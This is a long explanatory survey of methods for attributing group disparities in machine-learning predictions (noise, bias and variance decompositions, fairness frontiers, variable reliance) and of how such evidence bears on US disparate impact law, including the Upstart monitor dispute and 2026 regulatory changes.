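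Y − f = (Y − p) + (p − m) + (m − f).

Square both sides and average over people and datasets. The cross terms vanish, because the first and last brackets each average to zero and a new person's label doesn't depend on the training data. This leaves

average squared error = average of (Y − p)² + (p − m)² + average of (f − m)².

The first term is noise, the error that remains even if the lender knows p exactly. The second is bias in the statistical sense, the error from predictions that are wrong on average. The third is variance, the error from predictions that change with the training data. Averaging each term within each group and subtracting one group's averages from the other's splits the gap into differences in noise, bias and variance.

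| Situation | Noise, A / B | Bias, A / B | Variance, A / B | Total, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted class | 0.16 / 0.16 | 0.0225 / 0.1125 | 0 / 0 | 0.1825 / 0.2725 |
| Missing feature | 0.16 / 0.25 | 0.0225 / 0.0225 | 0 / 0 | 0.1825 / 0.2725 |
| Less predictable labels | 0.16 / 0.24 | 0.0225 / 0.0325 | 0 / 0 | 0.1825 / 0.2725 |
| Chance | 0.16 / 0.16 | 0.05625 / 0.05625 | 0.01125 / 0.01125 | 0.2275 / 0.2275 |

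When the model class is restricted, noise is 0.16 in both groups (0.8 × 0.2), so the whole gap comes from bias. When the labels in B are less predictable, noise in B rises to 0.24 (0.6 × 0.4) and accounts for 0.08 of the gap.

Chen and colleagues recommend a more flexible model class when groups differ in bias, more training data when they differ in variance, which often happens because one group is small, and new variables when they differ in noise. They also prove that if noise differs between groups, a model without new information can bring the expected gap to zero only by adding bias or variance. With less predictable labels, the best possible predictor uses u, v and the group and has errors of 0.16 and 0.24 for the two groups. The lender could equalise these errors only by making its predictions for group A worse.

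Noise is whatever the recorded features can't explain, so it depends on someone's choice of which features to record and is not a fixed property of people. In the second row of the table, the predictor and the population are the same as in the first, but the gap moves from bias to noise because v is missing from the lender's records.

In the last row, each run gives one group an error 0.09 higher than the other's. Chen and colleagues average over training sets before they compare the groups, so the positive and negative gaps cancel. Their three terms therefore explain the average gap of a training procedure, not the gap of one model.

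### When the metric counts errors

Most fairness metrics count wrong decisions and don't use squared error. For these, the decomposition still exists, but noise gets a weight that depends on the model:

weight = 2 × (chance that a trained model makes the best possible prediction) − 1.

The weight is 1 for people for whom the model always makes the best prediction and −1 for people for whom it never does. It can be negative because a random label sometimes matches a bad prediction.

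For example, the rule "predict u" is the best possible rule in group A, so its 20% error rate there is all noise. In group B the best rule is "predict v", which is also wrong for 20% of people. "Predict u" makes the same prediction as "predict v" for about half of group B, where noise adds errors, and the opposite prediction for the rest, where noise removes as many. Its noise term in B is therefore zero and its bias is 50 points. Its error rate is 30 points higher in B than in A because its bias is 50 points higher and its noise term is 20 points lower, even though the labels are equally random in both groups.

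When a developer compares the gaps of two models, noise cancels for squared error but may not for error rates. In B, for example, the noise term in the error rate is 0 for "predict u" and 20 points for "predict v". This undermines Chen and colleagues' suggestion that developers can use the comparison to measure the difference in bias without estimating noise, which is hard to do. Their appendix notes that the weight on noise depends on the model.

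### Incomes, intensive care and book reviews

Chen and colleagues tried the approach on three tasks. In the first, they predicted income in the Adult data with random forests that did not use gender. The model missed 44.8% of high-income women and 38.8% of high-income men. It wrongly predicted a high income for 11.1% of lower-income men and 3.3% of lower-income women.

To find how much of the disparity was due to variance, they trained on samples of increasing size n and fitted a curve of the form αn^(−β) + δ to each group's error rate. The constant δ estimates the error that would remain with unlimited data. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 examples cut the gap in false negative rates by 40%. The curves predict that with unlimited data the gap would be about 4 percentage points in false negative rates and 8 in false positive rates. The false positive gap was already about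 8 points, so more data would do almost nothing to reduce it. The curves can't show whether the remaining error is noise or bias, because δ includes both.

Chen and colleagues also tried to estimate noise separately, with less success. One method put the lowest achievable error rate between 10% and 19% for men and between 4% and 7% for women. Another put it between 0.1% and 4% for men and between 0.1% and 2.7% for women. The two ranges don't overlap for either group, so at least one method must be wrong. Both suggest more noise for men, which is plausible because about 30% of the men and 10% of the women had high incomes, and the lowest achievable error rate can be higher when labels are closer to evenly split. Chen and colleagues warn that no estimate of noise is guaranteed to converge on the true value without further assumptions about the data.

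A search for subgroups found a larger gap among executives and managers, where the model failed to identify 41.2% of high-income women and 15.7% of high-income men. In other occupations the gap was about 8 percentage points. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded features may explain pay better for male managers than for female managers, in which case finer job categories might help.

The second task was predicting deaths in hospital from the clinical notes of 25,879 intensive care patients in Boston. Error rates differed between ethnic groups, and differences in death rates don't explain this. Hispanic and Black patients died at similar rates (10.3% and 10.9%), but the model's error rates for them were very different. Among patients whose notes concerned cancer, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across groups. More training data didn't reliably reduce these errors, so Chen and colleagues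 recommend recording more about these patients, such as laboratory results.

The book reviews provide the most direct evidence for a cause. The task was to predict a review's rating from its text, and only 18% of the 13,244 reviews were of books by women. Squared error was 0.358 for women's books and 0.224 for men's. Chen and colleagues then fixed the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and added reviews of women's books until there were equally many. The error for women's books fell well below the error for men's. Changing the suspected cause and measuring the effect on the gap is more convincing than fitting a curve. The curves fitted for this task imply an error of about 0.001 with unlimited data, which is implausible because it would mean that word counts can predict ratings almost perfectly.

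### Image classifiers

Large neural networks can fit their training images almost perfectly, so Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) argue in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* that bias is close to zero. They say noise is also zero, because most image datasets store only one label per image and so record no disagreement. Variance then accounts for nearly the whole gap.

This would explain why many fairness methods work poorly in computer vision. A method that penalises a gap in error rates on the training data has nothing to correct if the network makes no errors there. Zietlow and colleagues found that a stronger fairness penalty on photographs of celebrities narrowed the gap in true positive rates but lowered accuracy for every group, including the one with the lowest accuracy. They had more success with the remedy for variance, generating extra training images for that group, which improved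 its results.

Perfect training accuracy doesn't imply zero bias, because bias compares the average prediction for new people with the best possible one. If a hundred retrained networks all misclassify the same new photograph, that error is bias, even if they fit their training images perfectly. The experiments support the advice to measure gaps on held-out data, but they don't establish that variance causes the gaps.

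### Attribution from one model or from none

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so some researchers look for causes in a single model's predictions. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) searches for subgroups in which a model's errors follow a different pattern. It reports bias if predictions for a subgroup are too high or too low on average, and variance if the errors are more spread out. Debelak interprets variance as a sign that the model is unreliable for that subgroup.

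"Bias" and "variance" mean something else in Chen and colleagues' decomposition, and the two methods can disagree. The best predictor that uses only u is right on average in both groups, but its errors are more spread out in B. When comparing A and B, this difference would be classified as variance in FairTree, although the restricted model class causes all of it. Noise also contributes to the spread, so if labels are less predictable in B, even the best possible predictor has more spread-out errors there. FairTree is better suited to finding where a model fails, and an auditor who also gave it v could discover that predictions are too low when v = 1.

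*A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition* (Hamman and Dutta, 2024) divides one model's demographic disparity, measured in bits, into a part that the labels also contain and a part that appears only in the predictions. If the label matches the group 90% of the time and the model is perfectly accurate, the disparity is 0.53 bits, all of it shared with the labels. If the labels are unrelated to the group and the model approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other, the disparity is 1 bit, all of it added by the model. For linear models, *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint* (2025) separates the effect of using group membership directly from the effect of features whose averages or correlations differ between groups. Both methods describe how a disparity arises in a given model, but they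 cannot establish whether another model from the same class would have had it.

In *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness*, Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker (2025) define D(x) as the probability of a positive label given features x, and compare its average in the two groups. This comparison depends on the population and doesn't involve the deployed model, so a disparity here comes from the data.

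D(x) still has to be estimated. Rudoler and colleagues fit one model for the label and another for group membership, and use the second to correct errors in the first. The remaining error is roughly the product of the two models' errors, so it is close to zero if either model is accurate. In simulations, their confidence intervals contained the true value more often than intervals based on one fixed model, and produced fewer false alarms about the population.

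In the worked population, D(x) is 80%, 50%, 50% and 20% in the four rows. It averages 50% in both groups, and 59% in both among people with positive labels. The data pass both tests, so the 30-point equal opportunity gap of "predict u" must come from the choice of rule. A violation in the data does not always carry over to the rule, although Rudoler and colleagues write that it carries over to any rule learned from the data. If everyone's probability is above a lender's cutoff, the lender approves everyone and a difference in average probability has no effect.

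### The fairness Pareto frontier

How much of a disparity could a better model remove? Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, answer this with the fairness Pareto frontier:

frontier(α) = the highest accuracy of any classifier whose disparity is at most α.

"Any classifier" means any rule that uses the available features, including a randomized one, so the frontier doesn't depend on a model class. The disparity can be in approval rates, accuracy or equalized odds.

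Wang and colleagues attribute the limit set by the frontier to the data and call it aleatoric discrimination. They attribute a model's shortfall from the frontier to choices made in development and call it epistemic discrimination. They borrow the terms from research on uncertainty. *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models* (2026) follows the usual definitions, in which aleatoric uncertainty remains however much we learn about the model, while better estimation, model selection and more data can reduce epistemic uncertainty.

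In the example population, the frontier for rules that use u and v is flat at 65% accuracy, because the rule "u and v" reaches the highest possible accuracy with no disparity. The 30-point gap of "predict u" is therefore entirely epistemic. If rules may also use the group, the frontier is flat at 80%. The rule "u and v" then falls 15 points short and has epistemic discrimination by this definition, although it treats the two groups identically.

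When labels are less predictable in group B than in group A, there is a real trade-off. The best rule that can use u, v and group membership has a true positive rate of 80% in A and 60% in B, and a false positive rate of 20% in A and 40% in B.

| Largest allowed gap in either rate | Highest overall accuracy | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| 10 points | 65% | 70% | 60% |
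| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Closing the gap between the groups lowers overall accuracy by ten points and doesn't benefit group B. With these features, the only way to close it is to deliberately make errors on group A. The frontier includes only the second column of the table, so it doesn't show which group loses accuracy.

### How to compute the frontier

Searching every possible classifier is infeasible, so Wang and colleagues search the possible results. With two groups and yes-or-no labels, any classifier's results fit in a table of eight numbers, which are the shares of positive and negative predictions for each combination of group and label. These numbers determine accuracy and all three disparities.

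The difficulty is that no classifier can produce some of these tables. If the features were unrelated to both group and label, for instance, every combination would have to get the same share of positive predictions. A theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in the 1950s describes which tables are achievable. Roughly, predictions can't carry more information about a person's group and label than the features do. Wang and colleagues turn this into an endless list of constraints and add them one at a time:

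1. Find the most accurate table that meets the fairness limit and the constraints added so far.
2. Look for the constraint that this table violates most.
3. Add it and repeat, up to 20 times in the experiments.

Stopping early leaves out some constraints, so the result is an upper bound on the frontier. Existing fairness methods provide a lower bound, since each trains an actual classifier. If the two bounds are close, both must be near the frontier. The constraints matter because without them the calculation gives an accuracy of nearly 100% at every fairness limit.

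To compute the upper bound, the algorithm needs the probability of each combination of group and label given a person's features. Wang and colleagues estimate these probabilities with a fitted classifier. They acknowledge that a finite dataset, the algorithm's settings and errors in the classifier can all distort the result.

### Standard datasets and missing values

On the Adult, COMPAS and German credit data and a survey of US high school students, the two best fairness methods came close to the upper bound. Wang and colleagues conclude that existing methods remove most epistemic discrimination on such data, so new methods of the same kind can improve on them only slightly.

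That conclusion assumes unlimited data. To avoid estimation error, Wang and colleagues trained the classifiers on an entire dataset and tested them on samples from it. This removes the variance that Chen and colleagues found important in the Adult data. A developer with a small sample could still be far from the frontier.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues erased each feature with a probability of 10%, 50% or 70% for one group (women in Adult, African-American defendants in COMPAS) and 10% for the other, then filled each blank with the feature's most common value. As more of the first group's data went missing, the upper bound fell, and so did the accuracy that a leading fairness method achieved at a given disparity. No algorithm could have avoided this, because the filled-in data no longer contained the erased information.

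But the developer chose to fill the blanks this way. Estimating the missing values from a person's other features, or recording which values were missing, would have kept more information and might have raised the frontier. The method counts the loss as aleatoric because it starts from the filled-in data, so, as with noise, whether a loss is attributed to the data or to development depends on where the analysis begins.

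Shizhou Xu (2026) extends the theory in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, measuring both accuracy and violations of equalized odds in bits, which also works for outcomes with many categories. Xu proves that a random mixture of two fixed predictors is enough to get as close as desired to any point on the frontier. The paper also identifies when fairness must reduce accuracy. If the features are unrelated to the group among people with the same label, and every label occurs in every group, then a predictor that satisfies equalized odds can do no better than one that ignores the group. The worked population doesn't meet this condition, because people with positive labels mostly have u = 1 in group A and v = 1 in group B. This is why using the group can raise accuracy there from 65% to 80% without creating a gap.

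### How much good models rely on race

People often suspect a particular variable, such as race. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measure a model's reliance on a variable by scrambling it, so that each person gets the value of someone chosen at random:

reliance = loss with the variable scrambled ÷ original loss.

A reliance of 1 means that scrambling the variable leaves the loss unchanged, and 2 means that scrambling it doubles the loss. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance among the good models in a class. "Predict v" has a reliance of 1 on u. "Predict u" has a reliance of 1.43, because scrambling u raises its error rate from 35% to 50%. An accurate model can therefore depend heavily on u or ignore it.

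Fisher and colleagues used this to study COMPAS without access to its formula. They trained flexible models to reproduce its violence risk scores for 3,373 defendants in Broward County, and kept those whose loss was within about 10% of a reference model's.

| Variables scrambled together | Reference model | Range among good models | 95% interval for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
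| Age, prior offences, felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

"All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful" concludes that race and sex play somewhere between no role and a modest one in the COMPAS score. To apply this range to COMPAS itself, the paper assumes that at least one good model in its class relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on unrecorded stand-ins for them, which the data can't confirm. The analysis also scrambles race and sex together, so the upper limit of 1.56 could come mostly from race or mostly from sex.

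Low reliance on race doesn't imply a small disparity. Fisher and colleagues note that prior convictions can act as a proxy for race where police arrest some groups disproportionately, and they treat prior offences as a legitimate variable in their analysis. A model that relies more on the group can even have a smaller disparity. In the worked population, "predict u" never uses the group and has a 30-point gap. The rule that applies "predict u" to A and "predict v" to B has no gap, but its reliance on the group is 1.75.

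The range also depends on the model class. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) trained accurate models on identical data and compared how they ranked the features. Models from different classes often disagreed, while rankings within a class agreed perfectly, with the partial exception of neural networks. On COMPAS data, the neural networks' rankings had an average correlation of only 0.55 with one another. A report on which features accurate models rely on should therefore cover more than one class.

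### Causes that none of these measures can detect

Every method above assumes the recorded labels are correct. Suppose group B's labels in the worked population are wrong, and its true labels depend on u just as A's do. "Predict u" is then right for 80% of each group, but accuracy measured against the recorded labels still differs by 30 points, and the decomposition still attributes that gap to the restricted class. A lender acting on this result might apply "predict u" to A and "predict v" to B. That rule is 80% accurate in both groups by the recorded labels, but by the true labels it is right for 80% of group A and only 50% of group B.

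Such errors are a serious possibility in criminal justice. Fisher and colleagues point out that arrests and convictions measure crime imperfectly, and that biased policing can distort both the outcome and the record of prior convictions. Chen and colleagues say their method does not address historical bias in labels.

Accurate labels can also record the wrong outcome. The intensive care study predicted death in hospital, which leaves out patients who die soon after discharge. If one group's patients more often go home to die, a model could predict hospital deaths equally well for everyone and still underestimate that group's risk of dying, and the data on hospital deaths would not reveal the error.

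A difference in noise suggests that the features explain one group's outcomes less well, but it doesn't show which features are missing. Features may be missing even when the noise is equal, because a new variable might make outcomes predictable in only one group. Missing outcomes are also a problem. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) derives conditions under which the true disparity stays within a limit when outcomes are known only for selected people.

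Finally, these measures can't distinguish between causal pathways. Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B have a degree, and people with degrees repay more often. Universities may have turned away qualified applicants from group B, or fewer people in group B may have applied. Either history could produce the same features, groups and labels in the lender's files, and then noise, bias, the frontier and reliance would be the same in both cases.

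Fisher and colleagues prove a link between reliance on a variable and its causal effects, but only for the true relation between features and outcome. The proof also needs strong assumptions, including that no unrecorded factor influences both the variable and the outcome, and that people of every kind could have had either value of the variable. Rudoler and colleagues avoid causal claims about group membership because it is usually unclear what it would mean for the same person to have belonged to another group.

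## Family-level evidence in audits and discrimination law

Under US disparate impact law, a court can hold a firm liable for a disparity without establishing what caused it, if the firm could have met its business needs with a smaller disparity. The law covers policies that apply the same rule to everyone but harm one group more than another without good reason, and the person suing doesn't have to prove that the firm meant to discriminate. Intentional discrimination, and decisions that explicitly use a protected characteristic such as race or sex, instead fall under disparate treatment law.

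### Three steps and the measurement each needs

The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in 1971 in an employment case, *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* Black and colleagues, in their paper on the legal duty to search, describe three steps that are broadly the same for jobs, housing and credit:

1. The plaintiff shows that a practice has a disparate impact on a protected group.
2. The firm shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need.
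3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that an alternative would serve the same need with less disparate impact.

To show a disparate impact, a plaintiff needs only a single-model metric, usually the difference in selection rates. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether a statistically significant difference must also be large enough to matter in practice. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (Auerbach, Liang and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey that found six courts in favour of considering practical size, three against and three without a clear position. To show a business need, the firm must show that its model predicts something useful, such as default. The last step requires evidence about models the firm did not use.

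In the worked population, a claim against "predict u" would probably fail at the first step, because the rule approves half of each group and the 30-point equal opportunity gap would not show up in selection rates. At the lender's new branch, however, the rule approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, the shares with u = 1. Suppose the groups there are the same size, v = 1 for half of each, u and v are unrelated, and the labels depend on them as before.

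| Rule | Approved, A / B | Accuracy, A / B | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| predict u | 60% / 40% | 80% / 50% | 65% |
| predict v | 50% / 50% | 50% / 80% | 65% |

The lender can answer that "predict u" predicts repayment better than chance. The plaintiff can reply that "predict v" is as accurate overall as "predict u" and approves equal shares of both groups. The lender might then object that "predict v" is much less accurate for group A.

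Legal authorities give little help with such objections. Black and colleagues report that some courts want an alternative to be "equally effective", while the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, has suggested "comparably effective", so in effect they disagree about the loss tolerance. Congress didn't settle the matter for employment in 1991. It told courts to follow the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before a Supreme Court decision it wanted to undo, but the law on that date was also unclear.

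Courts have also differed over cost. They have rejected some expensive alternatives, but one appeals court held that avoiding extra administrative expense does not justify discrimination. Credit regulators have gone further. When the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) acted against the finance arms of Honda and Toyota for letting car dealers mark up borrowers' interest rates, it named three alternative policies in each case, all of which would have reduced the lender's revenue.

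### The case for a duty to search

Plaintiffs usually have to find the alternative. Black and colleagues argue that this makes little sense for algorithms. Multiplicity means that when a model has a disparate impact, a less discriminatory model that is equally accurate almost always exists. If a firm could have found such a model with reasonable effort, the model it chose wasn't necessary. Black and colleagues therefore want firms to show, as part of the second step, that they made a reasonable search for alternatives before deployment. Plaintiffs could still point to an alternative that the search missed.

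Firms are also better placed to search for alternatives because they have the data and the code, and their developers already compare many models for accuracy. Black and colleagues would require firms to have processes for collecting or inferring people's group membership, measuring disparity before and after deployment, searching for alternatives and recording why the search stopped, and deciding when to adopt one.

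The proposal has some precedent. After *Griggs*, several appeals courts required employers to show that no acceptable alternative existed. In 1975 the Supreme Court described the three-step process that became standard, which instead required the plaintiff to show that one did. But federal guidelines from 1978 still told employers to look for alternatives when validating a hiring test, and in 2006 an appeals court again treated alternatives as part of the employer's burden. In 2013 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) put the burden on the plaintiff, reasoning that neither side should have to prove a negative. A duty to make a reasonable search avoids that problem because the firm only has to document its search, not prove that no alternative exists.

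In response to the objection about cost, Black and colleagues argue that some searches are nearly free, such as adding a disparity metric to the routine that already tunes a model's hyperparameters. Others need no new data. In one study of US tax audits, predicting how much money an audit would recover, instead of whether it would find fraud, reduced disparate impact. Black and colleagues would expect firms to make any change that pays for itself, to follow practices that independent research supports, and to spend more when the disparity is larger. They would not let firms count money already spent on the original model as a reason to keep it.

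The gains from searching are less certain than the costs. Black and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows in advance which change will reduce a disparity most, so a search may find only a small reduction.

Searching also leaves records of rejected models. Black and colleagues say a plaintiff could use these records as evidence that the firm knew of a less discriminatory option, and the firm would then have to justify its choice. But Laufer and colleagues found in retraining experiments that an honest search often rejects a model that later turns out to be less disparate. If only firms that search risk this liability, firms have a reason not to search. Black and colleagues' proposal reduces that incentive by presuming that a firm without a search process has failed in its duty.

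There is also a dispute over whether searching for a less disparate model is itself discriminatory. In 2023 the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious college admissions. Black and colleagues argue that a developer who compares racial disparities when choosing among models makes no decision about any individual because of race. They concede that training a model to equalise selection rates may raise legal concerns. A firm that retrains an ordinary model and picks the least disparate version may therefore face less legal risk than one that uses FaiRS, which takes the disparity into account during training. HUD (2026), in a proposal to change its rules, argues more broadly that the risk of disparate impact liability pushes organisations to consider race and to balance outcomes between racial groups, which the Constitution generally forbids.

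### Upstart

A dispute over the lender Upstart tested some of these arguments. Upstart, which uses machine learning and unconventional data to assess borrowers, agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found that the model approved Black applicants at a significantly lower rate than non-Hispanic white applicants. It then looked for alternative models by trying every subset of the input features and changing the hyperparameters.

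The monitor used the uncertainty in Upstart's own performance measure to decide which alternative models performed well enough. If an alternative's performance fell within that margin, the monitor saw a strong argument that it served the same purpose. Several models with smaller disparities met this standard. Upstart replied that the monitor's approach "would unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models" and declined to adopt it.

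The two sides reached an impasse, so no court ruled on whether the monitor's tolerance was legally correct. The work had taken almost two years, and Upstart replaced its model before the monitor could recommend an alternative. Black and colleagues take this as a reason to require firms to search for alternatives from the start. The case supports their claim that a limited search can find alternatives, but it also shows that multiplicity doesn't determine when models count as "equally accurate".

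### A definition based on projected performance

Laufer and colleagues propose that courts define a model as a less discriminatory algorithm if one can reasonably project that it will be at least as accurate as the original and have a significantly lower disparity in selection rates. At the lender's new branch, "predict v" meets this definition because only overall accuracy counts.

The definition uses projections because a rule can do well on all existing data and still be useless for new applicants. Testing on held-out data would normally reveal this, but no such data remain by the time a case reaches court, since a plaintiff could have built the alternative to fit everything available. The court therefore has to judge whether the results would carry over to new applicants, partly from how complex the alternative is.

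A court also has to choose which data to use. Suppose a firm has two models that look identical in development and picks one arbitrarily. Data on later applicants show that the other would have had less disparity. If the court uses those data, it will penalise the firm for something the firm could not have known. Laufer and colleagues recommend using only pre-deployment data to establish past wrongdoing or to encourage firms to search for alternatives. They recommend using all available data to decide which model the firm should use from now on. They leave open how a court should reconcile these aims in a single case.

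### When a zero-disparity alternative exists

A firm might argue that no accurate model can approve two groups equally if their members repay at different rates. Laufer and colleagues work out when this is true. They measure a model's utility as

U = true positive rate − λ × false positive rate,

where λ is the weight on wrongly approving someone. If group A has the higher rate of positive labels, some rule with zero demographic disparity has at least the same utility as the firm's model exactly when the model's utility is no higher than

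U* = 1 − min(n_A / n₊, λ n_B / n₋) × (r_A − r_B).

Here n_A and n_B are the group sizes, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative labels, and r_A and r_B are the groups' rates of positive labels.

Suppose there are 100 people in each group, 60 As and 40 Bs have positive labels, and λ is 1. A perfect model has a utility of 1 and a disparity of 20 points. Rejecting 20 qualified As or approving 20 unqualified Bs would close the gap with the least loss of utility. The first lowers the true positive rate by 20 points and the second raises the false positive rate by 20 points, so either change reduces utility to the threshold of 0.8, which corresponds to an accuracy of 90% in this example. If the firm's model is less accurate than that, a rule with no disparity can match it. Above the threshold, the lowest possible disparity rises steadily to 20 points for a perfect model.

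Since few models are that accurate, Laufer and colleagues conclude that different repayment rates alone will rarely make a good defence. But their theorem covers every possible way of assigning decisions to people, including rules that depend on knowing who will repay. They warn that the theorem doesn't show a developer could find or train the alternative.

The difference can be large when a lender uses only one feature, such as whether applicants have a degree. Suppose 60 of 100 As and 40 of 100 Bs have a degree, and 80% of people with degrees and 20% of people without them would repay. With λ = 1, approving everyone with a degree has a utility of 0.6 and a disparity of 20 points. The threshold is 0.88, so a rule with no disparity and at least the same utility exists. But the lender's only other rules are to approve everyone, nobody or only people without degrees, and none of these has a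 utility above zero. Choosing between rules at random doesn't help, because halving the disparity also halves the utility.

This lender does not have a less discriminatory alternative unless it records more about its applicants. Black and colleagues' claim that such alternatives almost always exist is therefore more plausible for a firm that can change its features, data or target than for one limited to fixed features.

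### Why the exact search is hard

Laufer and colleagues also prove that deciding whether any less disparate alternative exists is NP-complete, even if the firm knows how common each combination of features is in each group and how likely people with those features are to repay. No known method quickly solves every large case of an NP-complete problem.

The proof uses subset sum, the puzzle of deciding whether some selection from a list of whole numbers adds up to zero. Each number becomes a type of applicant. The number 5 becomes ten people from group A with identical features, 3 becomes six more people from group A with different features, and −8 becomes sixteen people from group B. All of them are labeled as qualified, and the proof adds unqualified applicants to make the groups the same size. A rule must treat applicants with identical features alike, so it approves equal shares of both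 groups only if the numbers for the approved types add up to zero, as 5, 3 and −8 do. The original model approves one extra person from group A, so only a rule with no disparity can improve on it. Any method that always found such a rule would therefore solve the puzzle. With 40 types of applicant, there are about a trillion selections to check.

Laufer and colleagues also give an efficient method for getting close to the lowest disparity, so they reject the argument a firm might make that this result means it couldn't be expected to search. If the law ignored reductions below some small amount, such as one percentage point, a firm could search until it was within that amount of the minimum and then stop. A plaintiff who found a much larger reduction would have good evidence that the firm hadn't searched thoroughly.

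The approximation assumes the same complete knowledge of the population, which no firm has. Worst-case hardness is also weak evidence that typical problems are hard. For example, the exact solver that Gillis and colleagues used on linear classifiers usually finished within an hour.

### Testing whether the current algorithm can be improved

A search on sample data can find an alternative algorithm that looks better only by chance. Auerbach and colleagues provide a statistical test that accounts for this. The analyst first lists the permitted algorithms and chooses how large an improvement to test for. An improvement must reduce the disparity without lowering accuracy for either group. The null hypothesis is that no permitted algorithm improves on the current one by the chosen amount. For example, an analyst could test whether any permitted algorithm halves the disparity while meeting the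 accuracy condition.

The test has four steps:

1. Split the data at random into a training set and a test set.
2. Use the training set to find a promising alternative by any reasonable search method.
3. Compare the alternative with the current algorithm on the test set. Resampling the test set gives a p-value, the probability of an improvement at least as convincing if the null hypothesis were true.
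4. Repeat with new splits and take the median p-value. Reject the null hypothesis if the median is below half the chosen significance level, so below 2.5% for a test at the 5% level.

Using the median makes the test harder to manipulate. If an analyst ran ten independent tests at the 5% level and reported only the best, the chance of finding a false improvement would be about 40%. Repeated splits of one dataset aren't independent, so the chance would be lower, but the analyst would face the same temptation that leads to D-hacking. Auerbach and colleagues prove that combining the splits reduces the risk.

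Auerbach and colleagues applied the test to an algorithm that a hospital used to choose patients for a programme of intensive care management. They rejected the null hypothesis, so the hospital could have improved both accuracy and fairness. They found that large improvements in fairness were possible without any loss of accuracy, but could not establish that large gains in accuracy were possible without any loss of fairness.

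This test is stricter than Laufer and colleagues' definition because it requires protecting each group's accuracy. At the lender's new branch, "predict v" removes the disparity in approvals and keeps overall accuracy at 65%, but accuracy in group A falls from 80% to 50%. So "predict v" counts as a less discriminatory algorithm under the definition but not as an improvement under the test.

Liu and Molinari (2024), in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, use a related standard without starting from a particular alternative. They plot each possible rule as a point whose coordinates are its expected errors in the two groups. A point is on the frontier if no other rule lowers either group's error or the gap between the two errors without raising another of these three quantities. The null hypothesis is that the current algorithm is on the frontier. Rejecting it means a less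 discriminatory alternative exists.

In the original worked population, the two groups' error rates are 20% and 50% under "predict u", 35% and 35% under "u and v", and 50% and 20% under "predict v". For any rule based on u and v, the two rates add up to at least 70%. All three rules reach that minimum, so they are on the frontier, where lowering one group's error rate means raising the other's. A correct test should therefore not reject "predict u", even though "u and v" is just as accurate overall and has equal error rates for the two groups.

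Liu and Molinari estimate the boundary of all these points from a sample. Because rules may be random mixtures, the points form a convex shape, one without dents or holes. How far the shape extends in each direction fully determines it, so estimating those distances is enough to test whether a point is on the frontier. They also estimate how far the current algorithm is from the fairest point. Their theory assumes that exact ties between decisions are rare, which is false in the worked population. For data like these, they suggest adding a little random noise to the features. They do not apply the method to a real algorithm in the 2024 draft.

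Both tests start by assuming that no alternative exists, so they suit a plaintiff who has to prove that one does. A firm can't use a failure to reject that assumption as proof that its disparity is unavoidable, because the sample may be too small. In Auerbach and colleagues' test, the search may also have missed a better algorithm. If courts adopted a duty to search, firms would need different evidence, such as an upper limit on how much improvement remains possible.

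### Tests when some outcomes are missing

Lenders rarely know whether rejected applicants would have repaid. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) extends the frontier method to this situation. It also allows different measures for accuracy and fairness, so a test can combine error rates with the approval rates that courts usually compare.

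They offer two approaches. The first makes the same assumptions as Coston and colleagues' outcome model, including that every kind of applicant had some chance of approval. It gives more weight to people whose outcomes were unlikely to be known. For example, if the lender approved a quarter of applicants like a given borrower, that borrower counts as four people.

The second approach requires no assumption about how the lender chose whom to approve, but it works only for certain measures, such as error rates combined with approval rates. It checks every set of missing outcomes that fits the data. If the current algorithm is off the frontier for all of them, the method constructs a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes were.

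That standard is demanding. For the lender that has always used "predict u", the weighting approach fails because nobody with u = 0 had any chance of approval. The other approach can't reject "predict u" either, because it is possible that everyone the lender rejected would have defaulted, and in that case no rule based on u and v makes fewer errors in group A. Liu and colleagues say that software and applications to real data are still in development.

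### US law in December 2026

The legal demand for this evidence has shrunk. Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to reduce their use of disparate impact, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. The effect varies by field because disparate impact has a different legal basis in each.

On April 22, 2026, the CFPB issued a rule that removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The rule took effect on July 21. The bureau's page on the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, states that the act "does not recognize disparate-impact liability". According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the bureau had never taken that position, and most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change.

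Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* points out that courts may read the act differently. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that the National Urban League and an association of community development groups challenged the rule in federal court in Massachusetts on October 29. Rouzer wrote this for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs.

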